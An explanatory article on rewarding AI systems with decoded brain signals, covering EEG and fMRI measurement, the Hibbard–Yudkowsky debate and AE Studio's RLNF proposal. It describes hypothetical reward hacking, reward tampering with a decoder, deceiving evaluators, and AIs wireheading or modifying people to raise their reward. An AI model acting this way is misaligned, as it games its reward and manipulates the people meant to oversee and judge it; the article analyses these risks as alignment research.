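# Training AI on Brain Signals as Reward, and the Risk of Reward Tampering and Wireheading

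## What does it mean to train an AI on brain signals?

Training an AI system on brain signals means recording a person's brain activity while the system works, turning the recording into a score, and adjusting the system so that it earns better scores. Engineers have mostly tried this with robots. More recently, some researchers have proposed it for AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to do what people want. They hope brain signals carry more information about a person's wishes than clicks, ratings and words do. Critics answer that a system rewarded for a brain state may learn to produce that state without doing good work.

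*Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) describes a typical set-up. A person watches a robot arm while wearing an EEG (electroencephalography) cap, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The arm has to pick up a red can from a cluttered tabletop and put it down elsewhere while avoiding the other objects. When the person notices what looks like a mistake, their EEG changes briefly, and a program uses the recording to estimate the probability that they saw an error. The higher that probability, the lower the robot's reward. The person doesn't press a button or give a rating. The training ran in simulation, with 12 human subjects.

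### The parts of the system

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it currently observes. In a robot or a chatbot, it is usually a neural network. A *reward* is a number that scores an action or its result, and *reinforcement learning* changes the policy over many attempts to increase the expected total reward. Training optimizes only the reward, so goals the designers had in mind but did not include in it have no influence on what the policy learns.

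This makes it hard to choose a reward even for a task as simple as moving a red can. Designers can use a sparse reward, given only when the can reaches the right place, but then nearly every early attempt gets no reward and the arm learns slowly. Or they can use a dense reward, a formula that scores every movement, but this takes work to write and tends to leave out things people care about, such as how close the arm may pass to a full glass. A brain signal could provide a score for each movement without the formula.

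The signal in question is the *error-related potential* (ErrP), a brief change in the EEG after a person notices an error, their own or a machine's. According to *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), its appeal as a stand-in for reward is that it arises automatically and involuntarily, so nobody has to interrupt the task to collect it. Earlier systems mostly treated it as an alarm that either went off or did not. The newer approach keeps the probability, which carries more information than a yes or no. Experiments differ in the exact formula, but a simple version would look like this:

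r = r_task + w × (1 − 2p)

Here r_task is the ordinary reward for the task, p is the estimated probability that the person saw an error, and w sets how much the brain signal counts. If p is 0.8, the term in brackets is −0.6, and with w at 0.5 the arm's reward for that movement falls by 0.3. If p is 0.5, the recording favors neither possibility and the term is zero. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) added such a signal to the reward of a seven-joint arm and varied its weight. The benefit depended on the weight, as one would expect, since a larger w also amplifies every false reading of the EEG.

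A trained model called a *decoder* turns the brain recording into the score p. Researchers train it beforehand on recordings they have labelled, for instance as "the person had just seen an error" or "the person had not". The decoder and the recording equipment together form a *brain-computer interface* (BCI), a system that records neural activity and passes it to a computer. Some BCIs also stimulate the brain, but a brain-based reward requires only recording. Besides EEG, the recording can come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which uses a scanner to measure blood oxygenation throughout the brain, or functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to measure it near the brain's surface.

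Chatbots learn from people differently, through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people look at a model's outputs and state which they prefer. *DIY RLHF*, a small implementation for learners, divides the procedure into a labelling process that collects the preferences, a *reward model* that learns from them, and a process that trains the system using the reward model. Training produces too many outputs for people to rate, so the reward model predicts how a person would have judged each one, and its prediction serves as the reward.

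A decoder and a reward model are easy to confuse because both produce a score that can serve as reward. The decoder computes its score from a recording of a person's brain activity, while the reward model uses the AI system's output and needs no person present. Scores decoded from a few people's brain activity could also be used to train a reward model, which would then score millions of outputs without further brain recordings.

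Here, *neural feedback* means a signal decoded from brain activity and used to train or steer an AI system, and *behavioural feedback* means the choices, ratings, corrections and words people use to judge one. Both are supposed to track the person's *intent*, which is what they would confirm they want the system to do if they were informed and had time to reflect. An ErrP is indirect evidence of intent because it shows that something struck the person as wrong at first sight, and people can change their minds on a second look.

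### Reward hacking, reward tampering and wireheading

*Reward hacking* is the general term for getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Suppose the arm in the example happens to take a route where its elbow blocks the person's view of a glass. The arm knocks the glass over, the person does not see it, the EEG shows no error, and the reward stays high. After enough repetitions, the policy favours that route. The equipment has worked correctly, but the reward is flawed because it depends only on the mistakes the person notices.

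*Reward tampering* is reward hacking by changing part of the process that produces the reward, whether the sensor, the decoder, the code or the person who gives the feedback. For example, a software agent with access to the computer that runs the decoder might alter a setting so that the decoder outputs a low error probability whatever the EEG contains. The person is included because, with neural feedback, their brain is part of the measuring instrument, and a lasting change to it alters later readings just as a change to the code would.

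*Wireheading* means driving a reward signal directly instead of achieving what the signal was meant to track. The Next Web (2021) traces the word to a 1953 experiment in which the psychologist James Olds inserted electrodes into rats' brains. The word now has two uses.

Writers on AI apply the term "wireheading" to machines. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* warns that an agent whose only goal is to maximise expected reward may "wirehead" its own reward function. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes the danger as applying to any AI that can easily manipulate its own mind. The simplest example is a program that writes the highest possible value into the memory location it reads its reward from. In this sense, wireheading is an extreme form of reward tampering.

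Others apply the term "wireheading" to people and animals. Tomasik uses it for faking an organism's own reward signals, as when people take drugs that mimic natural pleasure signals or electrically stimulate the relevant brain regions. Wireheading in people and wireheading in AI systems are usually separate, but when an AI's reward is based on brain signals, one can lead to the other. For example, if the decoder measures how pleased a person is, stimulating that person's pleasure circuits wireheads the person and also raises the system's reward. Stating who or what is being wireheaded each time helps avoid confusion.

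### Machines rewarded for human happiness

The proposal to reward machines for human feelings goes back at least to 2001, when Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines*. Hibbard (2001) argued that laws like Isaac Asimov's laws for robots could not keep very intelligent machines safe, because laws are ambiguous and somebody has to interpret them. He wanted machines to have emotions instead, above all love for all humans. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their basic values, with positive reinforcement when people are happy and negative reinforcement when they are not. The machines would also learn to predict future happiness and treat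 the predictions as reward.

Hibbard's plan involves no brain recording, but it places a learned recogniser between a person's inner state and the machine's reward, where the decoder sits today. Hibbard also foresaw one way a machine could game this reward. If it maximised average happiness, the deaths of unhappy people might reinforce it, so he advised against reducing its values to a single number and took a mother's love for each of her children as the model.

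Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then writing guidelines for safe AI, thought the plan fatal. *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), a message to a mailing list, records their exchange of May 2003. Yudkowsky objected that "euphoride" (evidently a drug of bliss) or an immense number of tiny mannequins with happy faces would satisfy the criterion. The scheme would appear to work until the AI had the power to make such substitutions. Hibbard answered that this described a crude stimulus-response loop, not intelligence. An intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared it to a baby, whose simple attachment to warmth and milk grows into rich values about its mother.

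A machine with an accurate model of what usually makes people happy can use it to find ordinary ways to raise the recogniser's score. If the model is good enough, it also covers unusual ways, and nothing in Hibbard's reply would make the machine choose an ordinary way when an unusual one scores higher.

Five years later, Yudkowsky raised two objections in *Magical Categories*. One is that a recogniser may learn a different rule from the one its trainers intended. He retells a story, which he admits may be a legend, about a neural network trained to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It did perfectly on the researchers' photographs but no better than chance on the Pentagon's, because the researchers' tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Similarly, a training set with smiles labelled positive and frowns, cats and boats labelled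 negative fits the rule "human smiles", but it also fits a rule that includes microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard had protested that a superintelligence would hardly fail to make a distinction that is trivial for humans. Yudkowsky agreed that seeing the difference is trivial, but replied that how a new case should be classified depends on human values, which the training examples do not contain.

His other objection assumes a perfect recogniser, one that counts exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into a permanent smile and copy them. This objection is the more serious of the two for neural feedback, because better decoders would reduce the first problem but not the second.

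In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) responded that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular kind of neural network, when reinforcement learning is only a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means. That is correct as a point of terminology, but the objection about the wired faces does not depend on the kind of network. The same year, another critic objected that the machine would simply find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard (2006) cited psychological research that distinguishes pleasure from a fuller kind of well-being, and insisted that there is a happiness other than drug-induced ecstasy. That is no doubt true, but the recogniser would have to tell the two apart, even in people the machine had acted on.

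Hibbard (2012) eventually conceded, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, that the AI would "maximize its reinforcement by modifying humans" to make them easier to satisfy, and described this as one instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning. He still rejected the claim about galaxies full of smiley faces, though he called it moot. His concession therefore covered tampering with people, but not the possibility that his recogniser would mistake a picture for a face.

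Nick Bostrom generalised the worry in 2014 under the name *perverse instantiation*, in which the AI does what the goal literally asks but in a way its programmers never wanted. A commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) follows his examples. An AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles. If it is told to do so without touching the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If it is told to make people happy, it implants electrodes in their pleasure centres and keeps them in a "bliss loop". Each change to the goal moves the intervention closer to the brain, and a reward read from brain signals starts there. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) used happiness only as an example and expected similar trouble with justice, freedom or democracy. *Superintelligence 12* argues that a clever machine would know what its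 makers meant but would still pursue the smile, because that is its goal.

### From faces to brain recordings

By 2012, when Hibbard withdrew his plan, engineers were already doing a modest version of it with real brains. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) traces robots that learn from EEG reward and error signals back to 2010. The engineers wanted robots to learn quickly and were not concerned with superintelligence. The two lines of thought met about a decade later, when people concerned with alignment began to ask how a BCI could help them.

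One of the earlier attempts at an answer is a 2021 post by the philosopher Robert Long, who took most of its ideas from conversations with the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Long asked whether brain recordings could supply existing alignment methods with more or better data, leaving aside the better-known hopes that brain-computer interfaces will make people smarter or let them merge with machines. Several of those methods depend on a person approving or disapproving of what an AI has done, and a yes or no provides very little to learn from. A brain recording might yield a richer approval signal, with more information about how the person thinks and feels. A reader suggested that it could even give separate scores for approval, disgust, amusement and so on at the same time, which people could not do themselves because nobody can introspect along fifteen scales at once. The same reader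 noted that some of the relevant structures lie deep in the brain, where they are hard to record.

Long acknowledged that this established little. Someone would have to train a decoder to link the signals to actual sentiments, which could be difficult given the range of human reactions. He also left open whether the result would be much better than asking people for a rating from 1 to 10. The method should be compared with such ratings because they take almost no effort to collect.

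In January 2023 a workshop put the idea on a list. It grew out of a meeting that the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, had held in Paris the previous November. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports that 16 technical researchers and domain specialists spent two hours collecting ways in which neurotechnology might help with alignment, and sorted them into six clusters:

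- BCIs to extract human knowledge
- neurotechnology to enhance humans
- research on how humans form values
- "cyborgism", the interleaving of human and AI thinking
- whole brain emulation, the running of a brain's functions on a computer
- BCIs to create a reward signal

The participants had two versions of the last of these in mind. In the first, very large numbers of people wear cheap BCIs that measure their well-being, and the data are later used to inform the training of AI systems. This is close to Hibbard's plan, but with a new sensor. In the second, the AI presents hypothetical actions to people and receives their neural responses as its reward in real time.

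The participants also ranked the clusters, and judged the approaches most likely to help with alignment to be the least feasible and the slowest to develop, so the hardware might arrive after the AI it was meant for. These rankings are the quick impressions of a small group. Nobody chose to join the breakout room on cost, so the organisers filled in those rankings themselves. Specialists took the reward-signal idea seriously enough to list it, but the workshop produced no evidence that it works.

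Donoso, who works at a neurotechnology company in Lausanne, gives the fullest argument that brain recordings might add to what an AI can learn about human values from behavior. Voluntary actions originate in the brain but reflect only part of what happens there. Text and ratings are products of those actions, so RLHF, which relies on ratings, captures only part of how people value things. Brain recordings are also incomplete, but they may include elements that never show up in behavior. Donoso proposes using these elements alongside ordinary training data, and one of his names for the approach is "reinforcement learning from human brain". He adds that some of the brain's valuation is automatic, which he thinks gives the signal a degree of objectivity that deliberate ratings lack.

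The paper is theoretical, and it is still a hypothesis that the extra information in brain signals is about intent. The part of B* that is missing from A could just as well reflect boredom, effort or a wandering mind. Donoso grants that the recordings are noisy and differ from person to person, and that a particular mental process cannot be straightforwardly inferred from an active brain region. Because the signal is automatic, a person cannot easily fake it, but also cannot take it back after thinking again.

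### AE Studio's proposal and Leventov's objection

An exchange in 2023, before Donoso's paper, framed the debate. AE Studio, a software consultancy with about 150 staff and a background in BCI work, published a list of ten neglected approaches to alignment that it thought worth pursuing. The fourth was "Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback", or RLNF. The company suggested that near-future BCIs might improve existing reward models, or make new ones possible, with reward signals that are more efficient, more faithful and tailored to the individual. It said the approach would be practical only if the gain in reward quality at least matched the cost of extracting the brain signals.

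The list rested on AE Studio's argument that it makes sense to try many unlikely ideas. If each approach i independently has a small probability pᵢ of proving crucial, the chance that at least one does is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). With a hundred approaches at 1 per cent each, this is about 63 per cent.

Roman Leventov, who writes on AI safety, objected in a comment that this kind of assessment counts only the upside. He argued that people should consider how likely an idea is to do harm, as well as its neglectedness, scale and solvability, and should limit the possible damage from each project. RLNF was among the ideas that looked risky to him, and he wrote that it "sounds like a direct invitation for wireheading to me". He did not elaborate, so it is unclear whether he meant an AI that seizes its reward signal, people kept in a pleasant state, or both.

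AE Studio replied that it was very sympathetic to the concern. It considered the approach promising if the "sub-symbolic" information in neural signals, which people do not put into words, led to better reward signals and a better understanding of human intent. But it conceded that a model could also use this information to trick the human evaluator more effectively. It thought this already happened to a lesser extent, and that both current and future training methods would have to deal with it.

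The reply broadened the objection more than it answered it, because trickery is a different failure from the one Leventov had named. An AI can mislead its evaluator without driving any signal directly. It shows the person something false, and the person's brain responds as if it were true. This is reward hacking as the term is used here, and it can happen even when every sensor and line of code is intact.

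The condition about cost does not cover this risk either, because a signal could be cheap to record and richer than any rating, and a system could still learn from it which falsehoods people fail to notice. Elsewhere in the original post, AE Studio set a stricter test for its BCI proposals. It warned that BCIs might give AI systems information useful for manipulation, about processes of human thought that people themselves do not know of, and it accepted that an agenda that cannot avoid such risks is not viable. Leventov doubted that a company's good intentions would settle the matter. He argued that the outcome may depend on how much information flows between the brain and the digital world and how noisy it is, regardless of who builds the device. If he is right, supporters have a problem, because a good brain-based reward needs a channel that carries a lot of information with little noise.

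AE Studio did not offer a plan for meeting the stricter test, and its priorities seem to have changed. In its current description of its alignment work, it still argues for trying many neglected ideas but does not mention neural feedback. It criticises RLHF for shaping a model's behaviour without aligning the underlying model, a criticism that would also seem to apply to a reward decoded from brain signals. AE Studio appears not to have published any experiments on RLNF.

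## What can brain recordings reveal about approval and error?

No instrument measures approval directly, so a decoder has to infer from voltages or blood oxygenation whether a person liked what they saw. Its accuracy depends partly on the instrument. An electrode on the scalp detects a reaction within a fraction of a second but gives little information about where in the brain it arose. A scanner that measures blood oxygenation can show where the reaction occurred, but its signal lags by several seconds.

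### Recording methods

Poole and Lee (2021) explain in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* that the voltage EEG measures comes from small electrical changes in neurons, which occur when a chemical signal reaches a neuron and alters the flow of ions across its membrane. A single change is far too weak to detect from outside the head, so the electrodes register only the sum of many simultaneous changes. The skull blurs this combined signal, which gives EEG poor spatial resolution, although its resolution in time is good.

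*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025) used an fNIRS headband that shines infrared light of two wavelengths into the forehead. Oxygenated and deoxygenated blood absorb these wavelengths differently, so the returning light indicates how well oxygenated the tissue is. Active brain tissue draws in fresh blood slowly, so the signal lags by 5 to 7 seconds. fMRI detects the same slow process magnetically, which works at any depth but requires the person to lie still in a scanner.

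Implanted electrodes do not record through the skull or rely on blood flow. In electrocorticography (ECoG), surgeons place the electrodes on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The recording is precise in space and time but covers only the patch under the electrodes. The need for surgery has so far confined the method to medical settings. The ratings below for resolution, depth and cost follow a comparison by Donoso.

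| Method | Measures | Resolution in space | Resolution in time | Lag behind neural activity | Depth | Practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | Low | High | Milliseconds | Cortex | Low; wearable |
| fNIRS | Blood oxygenation, with light | Low to medium | Medium | 5–7 seconds | Surface of the cortex | Medium; wearable |
| fMRI | Blood oxygenation, magnetically | High | Low | Several seconds | Whole brain | High; needs a scanner |
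| ECoG | Voltage on the cortex | Very high | High | Milliseconds | Cortex under the electrodes | Surgery; recording itself is cheap |

Because of the lag, a robot in training that moves once a second will have made five to seven more moves before the blood response to a bad one arrives. Santaniello and colleagues therefore score stretches of recording, mostly 5 to 7 seconds long, instead of single moves. That may be enough to tell a good stretch of play from a bad one, but it is a poor way to find out which move was wrong.

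### Error signals in the EEG

The term "error-related potential" covers several brain responses, whose timing depends on how the person learns of the error. *Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014) reviews more than a decade of work on them. When someone presses the wrong button, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp dips 50 to 100 milliseconds later. This dip is called the *error-related negativity*. A positive wave follows further back on the head, and its size varies with how aware the person is of the mistake. When people learn of the error only from feedback, such as a display showing that their bet has lost, the dip comes 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback and is called the *feedback-related negativity* (FRN).

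The brain also responds in a similar way when a person watches somebody or something else make a mistake, and neural feedback relies on this response. In experiments where a brain-computer interface moves a cursor, researchers subtract the average response to correct moves from the average response to wrong ones. The difference has a positive peak at about 200 milliseconds, a larger dip at about 250 and another large positive peak at about 320. The response most likely comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes that helps to evaluate the results of actions.

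These curves are averages over many trials. A single response is small compared with the rest of the EEG, but averaging makes it visible because the unrelated activity partly cancels. If that activity is independent from trial to trial, it shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. Poole and Lee illustrate the ErrP with an average of 185 trials from one person, which would reduce such activity by a factor of nearly 14. But a decoder that has to score a robot's movement right after it happens has only one trial to work with.

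Software usually filters out frequencies above 10 or 20 hertz, takes the voltages at a few electrodes over the front and centre of the scalp, and keeps the data from roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds after the event. A classifier then computes a weighted sum of the voltage samples and compares it with a threshold. Chavarriaga and colleagues found that studies often reported accuracies of 70 to 80 per cent, and that no classification method was clearly better than the others. Decoders tended to classify correct moves more accurately than errors, perhaps because errors made up only about a fifth of the typical training set.

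A decoder with 75 per cent accuracy can still raise mostly false alarms, and its alarms become less reliable as the robot makes fewer errors. Suppose it correctly classifies three-quarters of errors and three-quarters of correct moves, and 20 moves in 100 are errors. It flags 15 of the errors but also 20 of the 80 correct moves, so 20 of its 35 alarms are false. If the robot improves until only 5 moves in 100 are errors, about one alarm in seven is real. Reporting the probability of an error handles this problem better than raising an alarm, provided that someone keeps the decoder's assumption about the frequency of errors up to date.

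Attention also changes the signal. According to Chavarriaga and colleagues, people tend to produce smaller ErrPs when they monitor a device than when they control it. This is a drawback for neural feedback, because much of its appeal is that the person only has to watch.

### The slow response behind the forehead

An fNIRS headband can measure blood oxygenation in part of the prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead. Oxygenation there varies with mental workload, attention and decision-making. Santaniello and colleagues recorded 25 people while they watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander and the game *Flappy Bird*. In the watching condition, the software performed well for a while and then began to choose bad actions. The researchers trained decoders to distinguish good performance from bad using the viewers' blood oxygenation.

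The decoders had some success, but the labels were based on the quality of play, not on the viewers' opinions. For the finest-grained labels, the researchers averaged each action's distance from the actions of ten near-optimal policies. The brain signal therefore carries some information about whether play was going well. That could be because viewers disapproved of bad play, but it could also be because a crash is more interesting to watch than a smooth landing. Participants described watching the lander and *Flappy Bird* as "boring".

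### Value-related activity

Neuroscientists have found two brain regions whose activity is closer to what a designer of rewards would want. The *ventral striatum*, deep in the brain, responds when people expect a reward. The *ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (vmPFC), on the lower inner side of the frontal lobes, responds according to how much a person values what is in front of them. In the research that Donoso reviews, the vmPFC did this regardless of the type of goods on offer, which suggested that the brain uses a "common currency" to compare unlike things. The response also depends on how much self-control the person is exerting, so it is not a fixed measure of value.

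If a decoder could read the brain's value signal, an AI system could in principle learn how much better one answer is than another, whereas an ErrP indicates at most that something went wrong. No wearable device can currently read the value signal. The ventral striatum is far too deep for infrared light to reach, and EEG cannot separate either region's activity from that of the surrounding cortex. Measuring both regions requires an fMRI scanner or surgery. Surgical recordings have begun to supply training signals. Donoso cites a 2025 experiment in which Aquino and colleagues used recordings from electrodes in the cingulate cortex to guide a model in a decision-making task.

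Donoso hopes to avoid the need for an fMRI scanner by training models to predict fMRI activity from EEG. Such a model could use what scientists already know about how the two usually correlate. But its prediction cannot contain more information about a person's reaction at a given moment than the EEG does, so two reactions that produce the same EEG will also produce the same predicted scan.

### Dopamine, and why surprise is not value

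Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to signal to others, and popular accounts often treat it as the brain's measure of pleasure. An essay in Asterisk gives the more careful version: the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Poole and Lee give the formula as reinforcement learning uses it, which in slightly simplified notation is

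δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, V(s) is the future reward expected before the event, V(s′) is the future reward expected after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. If nothing further is due after the event, V(s′) is zero and the error is just the reward minus the expectation:

- Expected 8, received 8: δ = 8 − 8 = 0
- Expected 2, received 5: δ = 5 − 2 = +3

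The first outcome is better, but the second produces the larger signal. A robot rewarded with δ would get nothing for reliably excellent work once the person had come to expect it.

Summing the prediction errors over a whole task would avoid this problem under ideal conditions. With γ set to 1, the sum equals the total reward minus the person's expectation at the start. Maximising it would therefore be the same as maximising the reward if that expectation never changed and the equipment recorded every error, positive and negative. But real recordings miss a lot, and people who watch a robot for an hour change their expectations. Lowering what the person expects at the start also raises the sum as effectively as doing better work.

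Researchers have also long linked the FRN to prediction errors, on the view that it grows as an outcome falls further short of expectation. Huang and Yu (2014), in *The feedback-related negativity reflects “more or less” prediction error*, tested this with losses as well as gains. The FRN was more negative when an expected win failed to arrive, as the standard view predicts, but also when an expected loss failed to arrive, which is a good outcome. Huang and Yu suggest that the FRN may reflect whether an outcome is more or less than expected, rather than better or worse. If they are right, a decoder that treats the FRN as disapproval would penalise a robot for sparing its user an expected loss.

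The question is still open. *Action or Stimulus* (2026) describes more recent research in which the difference between good and bad outcomes comes mostly from an extra positive wave after good ones, called the reward positivity. *Prediction-error-dependent processing of immediate and delayed positive feedback* (Weber and Bellebaum, 2024) reports an experiment in which this wave reflected prediction errors for positive feedback but not for negative feedback. What engineers read as a sign of error may therefore partly be the absence of this wave.

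Responses to error are also hard to separate from responses to rarity, because errors in these experiments are usually rare and any rare event evokes a large positive wave about 300 milliseconds later (the P300). Chavarriaga and Millán's group tested the effect of rarity by making the machine err in 40 or even 50 per cent of cases. The ErrPs remained but were smaller, so rarity explains only part of the signal. A robot might therefore still be penalised for finding an unusual but perfectly good route to the can.

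Dopamine signals also depend on what the animal is doing. The Asterisk essay describes young songbirds whose dopamine neurons respond according to how close each note comes to the song they learned from a tutor. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, so wrong notes no longer prompt a correction. If human error signals behave at all like this, a recording with no error signal is weak evidence that the person saw nothing wrong.

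### Inferring a mental state from brain activity

A single brain region can be involved in several mental processes, so activity there does not by itself show which one occurred. Neuroscientists call inferring a mental process from brain activity *reverse inference*, and Donoso warns about it, citing 2006 work by Russell Poldrack. In the studies Donoso lists, the ventral striatum responded to expected rewards, but also to novelty, mental and physical effort, and the confirmation of a new rule in a reasoning task. If a scanner shows that this region became active as a person read a chatbot's answer, the person may have liked the answer, found it odd, or worked hard to follow it.

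Bayes' rule shows what is missing:

P(approval | activity) = P(activity | approval) × P(approval) / P(activity)

Experiments that measure activity in the striatum while people receive things they like estimate P(activity | approval). Using that activity as a reward requires P(approval | activity), the probability that a person approves given that the region is active. If the region is also active in many situations unrelated to approval, P(activity) is high and the inference is weak, even if approval reliably activates the region.

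A decoder is a partial remedy. It can combine activity from many places in the brain, and researchers can measure how often its guesses are right instead of assuming what activity in a given region means. Donoso suggests using fMRI to record the striatum, the vmPFC and three other value-related regions together, partly to control for factors such as novelty and effort. But the measured accuracy may not hold outside the situations tested. For example, a decoder trained only to tell good cursor moves from bad ones may not be able to tell disapproval from being startled.

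A classifier may also learn from eye movements instead of brain activity, because moving the eyes changes the voltage on the scalp. If the target in an experiment is always on the right, correct moves draw the eyes to the right and wrong ones to the left, and the classifier can score well on eye movements alone. Careful experimenters balance target positions to prevent this. Chavarriaga and colleagues report that studies have consistently found that eye movements have little influence on the signals used for decoding, but they still want researchers to check in every study with moving stimuli.

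Muscles in the forehead and jaw also produce voltages, mostly at frequencies above those that ErrP decoders keep. This contamination does not necessarily make the score less accurate, since a person who frowns at a mistake probably does disapprove of it. But a decoder that picks up the frown is detecting a facial expression, which a camera would do more cheaply. fNIRS tolerates movement better than EEG does, although Santaniello and colleagues still list motion as a problem.

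### Reliability and calibration

Would the same person give the same reading next month? For fMRI, Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, found that the answer was often no. They used the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), which for two sessions is

ICC = (B − E) / (B + E)

where B is the variation between people and E is the variation that remains when the same people come back. It is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same position relative to everyone else, and values below 0.4 count as poor. Across 90 experiments the average was 0.397. Elliott and colleagues also analysed 11 tasks from two newer datasets, in which 65 people in all had repeated their scans some months later. The regions that the tasks were meant to activate had ICCs between 0.067 and 0.485.

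Deep regions were less reliable than the cortex, which is a problem for recordings of the ventral striatum. Later reward studies broadly agree, with exceptions. *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* (2025), a small study, reports ICCs of 0.07 to 0.15 in a task with money at stake and about zero to 0.36 in another reward task. *Striatal Response to Reward Anticipation as a Biomarker for Schizophrenia* (2024) reports moderate reliability over three months in 55 healthy people and poor reliability in 67 patients.

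Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) replied in *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable* that reliability depends on what one measures. Elliott's group had mostly looked at average activity in single regions, and measures that combine activity across many locations can be much more reliable. In the preprint, *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, they cite eight studies of pain and a large study of emotional images, with short-term ICCs above 0.75. This is encouraging for decoders, which also combine many measurements. But pain may be an easy case, and approval of a paragraph may not have an equally distinctive pattern.

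The critics also noted that some uses of fMRI do not require reliable differences between people, and training an AI on one person's reactions may be such a use. The ICC measures how consistently people differ from one another. If everyone's striatum responded to a win by about the same amount, the ICC would be close to zero, but a decoder could still tell wins from losses. A reward needs a signal that rises and falls with one person's judgements. The low ICCs do not show that fMRI lacks such a signal, but they are a reason to avoid comparing one person's readings with another's.

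ErrPs are fairly stable over time. Chavarriaga and colleagues cite decoders that performed as well several months after calibration as they had at first. In another experiment, six people watched a cursor, a simulated robot and a real robot, and their ErrPs were similar in shape and size across all three but differed in timing. A decoder set up for one task may therefore need only a short adjustment for the next, though accuracy usually drops in more complicated settings.

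Decoding signals from new people is a bigger problem. Santaniello and colleagues trained fNIRS decoders on one participant each. These decoders could tell good play from bad in the same participant's other recordings, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.79, but none worked on anyone else. Decoders trained on a group also mostly failed on new people. Calibrating them on about a fifth of the new person's data raised the average score across the six conditions only from about 0.49 to about 0.55, and guessing gives 0.50.

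Calibration also takes people's time, since someone has to watch a machine make known mistakes. Engineers have tried to shorten this by borrowing data from other people or other tasks, and *A generic error-related potential classifier based on simulated subjects* (2024) replaces the people with simulations. But calibration doesn't determine how to combine several people's scores into one reward. Someone whose brain reacts strongly will count for more than someone whose brain reacts weakly unless the designers put everyone's scores on the same scale, which also erases any real differences in how much each person cares.

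## How do robots and game agents learn from brain signals, and how well?

Engineers usually add a decoded brain signal to the reward a robot already gets for its task. This is a form of *reward shaping*, the use of extra rewards to guide an agent (the robot or program in training) when the task reward alone comes too rarely to learn from. The procedure has five steps:

1. Calibrate the decoder on labelled recordings of people watching a machine make right and wrong moves.
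2. Record a person's brain activity while they watch the agent.
3. Decode the stretch of recording that follows each move into p, the probability that the person saw an error.
4. Convert p into a reward, multiply it by a weight and add it to the task reward.
5. Update the policy so that moves with a higher total reward become more likely, then return to step 2.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* combines the two rewards as

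r_total = r_env + α(0.5 − p)

This is the formula given earlier, apart from a factor of two in the weight α. The task reward, r_env, consisted of a bonus for success and penalties for collisions. The learning algorithm stores each move with its reward and reuses it many times, so one reaction can affect the policy more than once.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, an earlier study by the same group at Korea University, uses 1 − p instead, which is never negative. The arm therefore gets at least a little reward at almost every time step, even when the decoder is nearly certain of an error. This does no harm if every attempt lasts equally long, because all policies then get the same bonus. But if an attempt ended as soon as the can was in place, the arm could collect more reward by taking longer.

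### Why a noisy decoder can still be useful

Suppose a decoder flags 80 per cent of real errors but also 20 per cent of correct actions, and each flag costs the agent 1. Action A is wrong 10 per cent of the time and action B is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Their average rewards are:

- A: −(0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = −0.26
- B: −(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = −0.38

More than two-thirds of A's flags are false alarms, yet A still earns more than B, as it should. In general, if the decoder flags a share h of errors and a share f of correct actions, an action that is wrong with probability q earns on average

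−[f + (h − f)q]

If h is greater than f, and both are the same for every action, the action with fewer errors always earns more on average. Noise still slows learning, because it shrinks the difference in average reward between the two actions from 0.20 with a perfect decoder to 0.12 and adds random variation. For the difference to reach twice its standard error, the agent would have to try each action about 30 times with the perfect decoder and about 120 times with the noisy one.

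The noise doesn't change the ranking because it is the same for both actions. If the decoder missed far more of B's errors than A's, B could rank above A.

### Live, replayed and predicted reactions

Researchers nearly always train the decoder offline, before the agent starts to learn, and most then keep it fixed. Feedback during the agent's training can be live, replayed or predicted. With live feedback, a person watches the agent as it learns, and their reaction to its latest move affects what it does next. With replayed feedback, the software feeds the decoder old brain recordings, often of people who were watching something else. Predicted feedback needs no recordings during training, because a model estimates from the situation how a person would have reacted.

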